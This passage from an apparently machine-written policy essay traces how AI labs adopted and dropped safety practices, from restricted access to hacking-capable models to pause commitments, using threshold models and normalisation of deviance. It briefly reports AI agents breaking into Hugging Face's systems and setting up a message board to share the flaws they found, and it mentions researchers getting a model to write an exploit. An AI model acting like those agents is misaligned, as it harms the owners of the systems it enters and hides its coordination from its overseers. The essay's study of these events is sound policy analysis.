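Google had the best opportunity to learn from Anthropic, because it had been a Glasswing partner since April. Its Fairwind Program, launched five months later, also gives priority to organisations that many people depend on. But Google sells cloud services to such organisations and had built its own tool around its first restricted model, so it had less need to copy Anthropic's design.

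Copying, or at least rivalry, may better explain how much the companies gave away. OpenAI offered defenders $10 million in credits in February, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in April. OpenAI later announced a $1 billion programme of subsidised access, training and partnerships. Governments had not asked for these particular amounts, and each company gains customers by subsidising its own models.

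Anthropic's example may also have made it easier for OpenAI to delay its next general model, Astra. OpenAI did so in August, after safety tests found that Astra had reached the Critical level in hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). This is better evidence of uptake than any of the cyber versions, because Astra was OpenAI's main product. But OpenAI's own scaling policy already called for stronger safeguards at that level, so it would have had a reason to wait even if Anthropic had never withheld Mythos Preview.

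### What part governments played

Anthropic briefed the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the Commerce Department on Mythos Preview, but it presented the restriction as its own choice. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangers such as hacking, told Axios that the company decided to restrict access after "overwhelmingly clear" feedback from a smaller trial. On 2 June, hours after Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Trump signed the executive order on voluntary early access. CyberScoop calls the order scaled-back.

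Ten days later the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. As a result, the defenders it had vetted also lost access to Mythos 5.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming more often. The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations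 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the danger. The complaint was fair, since a company can't repair a fault that nobody has described. But Anthropic also had an interest in playing down the fault, and most of the public account of it comes from Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

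The American government has since begun helping to decide who can use the models for the most dangerous work. It helps Anthropic review every application for Specialized Access, so a choice that began as the company's now depends partly on officials. OpenAI has partnerships with seven countries and with EU institutions, and Google included governments among its first users. These governments want the models for their own defence, which gives them a reason to support restricted access as well as to enforce it.

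### Publicity, computing power and the choice of defenders

Altman's reported remark repeats a suspicion critics had of OpenAI in 2019, that a company advertises its model by calling it dangerous. But the flaws were real. The maintainers of OpenBSD and two other widely used projects fixed the examples Anthropic described in April, and Google fixed a serious flaw in Chrome that OpenAI had found with GPT-5.6-Cyber. An accurate warning can still be good publicity, and OpenAI now promotes its own models with similar counts of the flaws they find.

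Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to serve everyone. It priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output. Two months later, Mythos 5 cost $10 and $50, or 60% less. Even then, Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans after two weeks until it had more capacity. A shortage could help explain why so few organisations got Mythos Preview, but not why Anthropic kept blocking hacking requests on Fable 5, which runs on the same model and which anyone could buy.

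The most lasting objection is that a few companies now decide which defenders get the best tools. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, and a security firm without access may lose business to one that has it. Google published no selection criteria when it announced its first restricted model, as TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* noted. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that vetting favours large companies, while the volunteers who maintain the open-source software those companies' products rely on must deal with whatever the new tools find.

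OpenAI's answer is to verify people by objective criteria. It wrote in April that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Anthropic now accepts individual maintainers, and in August it set up a $35 million credit fund for open-source security. These steps address much of the objection about small defenders, but the companies still decide who qualifies. Anthropic also judges for itself whether a user has broken its policies, and if so it can narrow or withdraw their access.

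Finding flaws helps defenders only if someone repairs them. By June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) doesn't give the number repaired, but says that checking, reporting and patching them had become the bottleneck. The clearest early count of repairs comes from a publicly available model. CyberScoop reports that Claude Security, then running on Opus 4.8, had helped patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

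GPT-6 Cyber has widened the gap between finding software flaws and repairing them. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and its maker, Mozilla, began releasing fixes soon after receiving the reports. The researchers also built working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. The same kind of study in July, with an earlier model, had produced 166. Until maintainers repair such flaws and users install the updates, anyone who finds them with another model can exploit them.

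Vetting can also fail if someone steals an approved user's account, so the companies require strong login security. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individuals since September. Vetting users also does not control what the model does. Two OpenAI employees said the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems had set up a message board to share the flaws they found. OpenAI said GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved, but it advises customers to run such models in isolated environments, and it trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits researchers set.

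### What had changed since GPT-2

In 2019 OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because of harm it could only predict, based on its own judgement of sample text. In 2026, by contrast, companies could show outsiders a software flaw that a model had found, and the software's maintainers could confirm it. Attackers had also begun to use AI. According to Axios, China had used Anthropic's models to automate a spying campaign against 30 organisations. Critics could still dispute how much more harm the new models would enable.

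Far fewer people could also copy these models than could copy GPT-2, which two students had reproduced with borrowed computing power. The known rivals to Mythos Preview came from companies that also restricted their most permissive versions. This protected the practice from a freely available copy like the one that had made GPT-2's staged release pointless.

Companies had also begun to sell restricted access. OpenAI earned nothing from the versions of GPT-2 it held back, but vetted customers pay for Mythos 5, and GPT-6 Cyber was OpenAI's fourth model for security work in 2026. The research firm Gartner expected spending on AI cybersecurity to nearly double that year, to $51.3 billion. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to keep these programmes, which are weaker evidence that the companies are making a sacrifice. Anthropic did give up public sales of Mythos Preview, although Graham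 said it had never formally planned to sell that version to everyone.

The head start may be no longer than in 2019, when withholding GPT-2 gained perhaps four to seven months. Graham expected rivals to release models as powerful as Mythos Preview in six to 18 months, but OpenAI was selling one with nearly the same CyberGym score about two weeks later. That model had safeguards, so attackers could not use it as freely as its developers could. Defenders' head start lasts until somebody releases a comparable model without safeguards, which Anthropic thought in June could happen within six to 12 months.

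## What made practices last or lapse

How quickly a practice spreads is a poor guide to how long it will last. The practice of restricting access to models capable of hacking spread to a third company in under six months. Staged release spread to a third group even faster in 2019, but OpenAI released its next language model by a different method the following year. Model cards took years to catch on, and California now requires large developers to publish something similar.

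### The nine cases side by side

The first mover counts as the first adopter, so the third column shows how long the second follower took. The dates are of public announcements, and some companies may have started earlier in private.

| Practice | First mover | Time to third adopter | Main route of spread | Strongest evidence of uptake | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and system cards | Google researchers, 2018 | About four years at most | A website's template, then a White House pledge | OpenAI published cards years before any government asked | Routine, and partly required by law |
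| Staged release by size | OpenAI, February 2019 | 3 months | Public example and personal persuasion | A student withheld a model he had said he would publish | Largely replaced by control over who gets access |
| Red teaming | DeepMind, February 2022 | 13 months | Staff changing employers, then government requests | OpenAI changed GPT-4's training after outside experts tested it | Routine, with outside auditors promised by 31 December |
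| Bug bounties | Twitter, July 2021 | 27 months, or no third lab for universal jailbreaks | A White House pledge and a borrowed design | Anthropic reported that participants had beaten its safeguards | Still running, but an automated system did better in one comparison |
| Scaling policies | Anthropic, September 2023 | 8 months | Advice from METR and the Seoul pledge | OpenAI delayed its next main model, Astra, over its hacking ability | Twelve companies have one, and some laws require them |
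| Biological safeguards | OpenAI, April 2025 | 3½ months | Mostly a common cause, as similar models arrived together | Google kept its safeguards after an analysis cleared the model | In use at three leading labs |
| Not penalising reasoning | OpenAI, March 2025 | 19 months, counting stated policies | Published research and a joint paper | Companies reported their own breaches | Three labs support it, but models write down less |
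| Pause commitments | Anthropic, September 2023 | 8 months | Scaling policies and the Seoul pledge | None while Anthropic's promise was in force | Four leading companies have weakened or dropped them |
| Restricted access to hacking models | OpenAI, February 2026 | 5½ months | Mostly a common cause | Anthropic gave up public sales of Mythos Preview | Growing at three companies |

The newest practices have had little time to lapse. Restricted access has existed for ten months, about as long as OpenAI took to finish releasing GPT-2.

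Two practices clearly lapsed, for different reasons. Staged release became pointless once anyone could download an equivalent model. The pause commitments still had a purpose, but companies abandoned them as competition made them harder to keep.

### Why similar groups can end up with different norms

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) studied decisions that depend on how many other people have already made them, such as joining a strike or walking out of a dull lecture. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person does. This is the point where the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person.

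Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, meaning the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, only one person riots. A newspaper would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical.

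Average willingness can also be a misleading guide to how many people will act. In another calculation, Granovetter kept the average threshold at 25 and varied the spread. The number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 once the standard deviation passed about 12.2. Similarly, labs in an industry where every lab adopts a safety practice may not care more about safety, on average, than labs in an industry where only one does.

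This example applies the idea to five labs, using illustrative numbers. Keeping up a practice costs the labs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 respectively. The practice is worth 1 to each lab, plus 1 for every other lab that has adopted it, perhaps because customers come to expect it. A lab adopts or keeps the practice if it is worth at least what it costs.

| Lab | Cost at the start | Worth when the lab's turn to join comes | Cost after a general rise of 1 | Worth when the lab's turn to leave comes |
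|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

Lab A adopts the practice alone because the benefit to it and the burden of adopting are both 1. A's adoption raises the benefit to lab B to 2, which is at least as large as B's burden, so B adopts too. C, D and E then follow in turn.

If B's cost is instead 2.5 at the start, A still adopts the practice, but it is worth only 2 to B, so B does not. It is also worth only 2 to C, D and E, whose costs are even higher, so adoption stops at one lab.

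If B's cost rises to 2.5 after all five labs have adopted the practice, none of them drops it. B has four fellow adopters, so the practice is worth 5 to it, and the other labs' costs have not changed.

If every lab's cost rises by 1 instead, they all drop the practice. E leaves first, because the practice is worth 5 to it and now costs 6. With E gone, the practice is worth 4 to D and costs 5, so D leaves. C leaves next (worth 3, cost 4), followed by B (worth 2, cost 3) and A (worth 1, cost 2). Granovetter called this kind of unravelling a "reverse bandwagon".

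A norm can therefore survive shocks that would have stopped it from forming, but not a cost increase that affects every lab. In this example, an increase of just 0.1 for every lab would end the norm, because E gains only just enough from the practice to keep following it, and each lab that leaves makes the practice less valuable to the rest. Labs with a wider margin between benefit and cost could absorb a larger increase.

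Chance can help a norm get started. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let people in the model sometimes act against their thresholds, and found that this made the results less sensitive to small gaps between thresholds. In the example, if B adopts at a cost of 2.5 because one executive likes the idea, C finds the practice worth 3 and joins. D and E follow, which gives B a good reason to stay. But chance had much stronger effects in larger groups, so a handful of frontier labs cannot rely on it.

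The cases fit the model loosely. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the practice of publishing model cards survived, as the model predicts after a shock to one lab. Competition gave every leading lab more to lose by pausing, and at least four of them retreated. However, in the model a company either adopts a practice or doesn't, while real companies can keep a policy's title and remove some of its contents.

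### Seven conditions tested against the cases

Seven conditions might help a practice last. Nine cases are too few to separate their effects, since seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways. A counterexample can still show that a condition is unnecessary or insufficient.

Practices are easier to keep up when they take little money or effort, as when Anthropic's biological classifiers became much cheaper to run. That isn't sufficient, because a company can produce a marked-up copy of a revised policy in minutes, yet only Anthropic publishes them. The burden can also change over time. A pause commitment requires almost nothing of a company until a model reaches the threshold, when pausing may mean losing its lead.

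Companies have a reason to continue restricted access because vetted customers pay for it. Nobody pays a lab to avoid penalising its models' reasoning, yet three labs still treat such penalties as mistakes. Revenue can also change what a practice allows. OpenAI, for example, advertised that its newer hacking model would do work that the previous one had refused.

Visibility helped model cards last, because reporters noticed within days when one was missing. Anthropic's pause commitment lapsed even though it was well known. Readers notice a missing document more easily than an altered one. Zhu found that companies had changed the text of nine files while keeping the same web address or version label, and two of those changes were material. Anthropic's separate compliance framework lists the changes across four versions, but the company has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers cannot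 check the list.

A default or template spreads the form of a practice more reliably than its substance. Hugging Face's site made model cards common, but few of them discussed ethics or limitations. METR's *Published company policies* links to free example safety frameworks, including one for companies that have not reached the frontier, but not every company that promised a framework has published one. Companies also adopted restricted access without any shared template.

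A neutral body can spread a practice to companies that would not copy a rival, as METR and the governments at Seoul did with scaling policies. But advice alone can fail. Salesforce consulted the Partnership on AI in 2019, then released its full model although the nonprofit's staff had not recommended doing so. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes using organizations that can withhold something researchers want. Conferences could reject safety papers that lack independent checks, and funders could spend 5–10% of their safety budgets on attempts to refute prominent claims. These proposals concern research standards, but the same reasoning would apply to a large customer that refused to buy from a lab that had not had an outside audit.

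A law can keep a practice from disappearing but still let it weaken. California requires large developers to have a framework but lets them choose its thresholds. The EU's Code asks for a list of changes, but Zhu points out that neither it nor California's law requires companies to identify every altered commitment. Companies must send the EU's AI Office each update within five business days, so the office could compare the versions itself. Practices can also last without a law, as bug bounties have.

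The biological safeguards were harder to drop because scaling policies call for them and bounties test them. The pause commitment was also closely linked to other practices, but Anthropic removed it from its scaling policy and kept much of the rest of the policy.

A simpler pattern fits the cases better than any of these conditions: no practice still in force has regularly required a company to hold back its main product, whereas pause commitments could have. Restricted access came closest when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, but two months later the company was selling a more advanced model to the public with safeguards. OpenAI's delay of Astra and Anthropic's delay of its next training run show that companies will sometimes wait, but these were individual decisions and don't show that a company would keep waiting each time a rule required it.

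### When lapses become normal

A safety practice can also lapse without anyone deciding to end it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People depart from a safety standard, no disaster follows, and the departure gradually becomes the new standard.

Vaughan developed the idea in a 1996 book about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts the decision to launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, warned that cold could affect the rubber O-ring seals and advised against launching below 53°F. Under pressure from NASA, their managers overruled them, and the shuttle took off at 36°F.

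Vaughan found from the records that NASA had consistently followed its own decision procedure, although she had expected to find managers who had knowingly broken the rules. Engineers had seen problems with the seals on earlier flights and tried to fix them. Because the shuttle kept returning, NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. Engineers and managers could "carry on as if nothing was wrong", according to Vaughan's book, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and investigators reached similar findings to those about Challenger.

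Some writers now see the same process in AI and worry that companies will keep relaxing their security standards as long as no attack causes conspicuous harm. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, discusses Johann Rehberger's essay on prompt injection, the use of hidden or hostile text to hijack an AI system.

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, make a broader claim. They compare AI companies with the organisations behind Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, and identify four mechanisms:

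- Production pressure makes safety work look like delay, until people who urge caution have to prove that a launch is dangerous.
- Past success gives false assurance, because each uneventful release seems to confirm that the tests were adequate.
- Structural secrecy, which results from the ordinary division of work, keeps warnings from reaching people who could act on them.
- Independent oversight erodes as regulators come to rely on the companies they oversee.

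Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that "consistency is not proof". They chose historical cases that ended in disaster, so their comparison cannot show how often organisations drift in this way and recover. They suggest checking whether companies revise their policies after new safety information, which would point to learning, or after competitive events, which would point to decaying standards.

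Zhu's data are inconclusive. Most changes to existing commitments weakened them, which fits decay. But companies were quieter about weakenings in seven of the eight revisions they had described publicly. Structural secrecy would leave gaps in a company's account of its changes, but it would not make the company quieter about weakenings. The pattern fits decoupling better, since a company keeping up appearances would say more about what it adds than about what it loosens. Zhu thanks Barkett for early discussion of the study, so the two projects are not entirely independent.

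The individual cases also differ. Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment openly and before any model had triggered it, so the withdrawal was not a series of tolerated lapses. Anthropic's standards on penalising reasoning became stricter after its early mistakes. The GPT-2 releases look more like Vaughan's process, because OpenAI released each larger version after finding little or no evidence of misuse. Barkett and colleagues instead want a release to advance only on positive evidence that it is safe.

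OpenAI's security before its agents broke into Hugging Face is a closer match, if executives did ignore staff concerns, as reported. The break-in then interrupted the process. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the break-in forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. A visible failure can restore caution, but nobody should rely on that when the first serious failure might be irreversible.

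### Whether first movers are enough

Anthropic has long defended relying on individual companies to move first. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) presents Anthropic's "race to the top" as a way to show that a careful company can succeed commercially. A willing company can also act while legislators are still debating, and its mistakes are easier to correct than a bad law.

Early laws might also have aimed at the wrong dangers. Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly how the risks would appear or how to test for them. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required disclosure, hoping the evidence would make later rules more precise. The history of scaling policies supports part of this argument, since European and Californian rules now call for the written thresholds that companies tried first.

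Amodei no longer thinks disclosure is enough. He wants outside experts to test the most powerful models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a release, much as America's Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft. His November proposals went further. According to Mowshowitz, they included evaluators with "employee-like access" inside companies and a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

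Supporters of binding rules think this change of mind came late. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Axios that companies could have prevented the race from escalating by pushing to turn their voluntary commitments into law (*Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, 2026). Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies which write and judge their own rules will weaken them under competition, even if nobody is negligent. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Amodei's company was leading the race and preparing to sell shares.

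Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. They did not ask for a slowdown now, but they evidently doubted that companies could arrange one without government help.

Binding rules can fail too. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* warns of regulatory capture, in which leading companies shape rules that keep out competitors, especially developers of open models. Mistral, which makes such models, told Axios that it is risky for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Mandatory tests also protect people only if the examiner is independent of the company, which makes the FAA an awkward model. Barkett and colleagues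 describe how Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX on the agency's behalf, and how FAA managers overruled their own engineers.

The five-lab example suggests that which lab a law binds matters as much as how strict the law is. Suppose every lab's cost has risen by 1, and a law requires only lab A, the original first mover, to keep the practice. The other four still drop it. If the law instead binds only lab E, the most reluctant, the practice is worth 5 to D, which keeps it, and so do A, B and C. A promise by the most willing company can start a norm, but it cannot stop the others from dropping the practice when costs rise for everyone.

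This result depends on the practice becoming more valuable as other labs adopt it. That is plausible for model cards, which customers and reporters come to expect. Pausing may be closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by continuing, whatever its rivals do, even though all would be better off if all stopped. In that case, a rule would have to cover every company able to build a comparable model, not just one reluctant lab. American legislators would struggle to write such a rule alone, because several of the developers without a published safety framework, such as DeepSeek, are Chinese.
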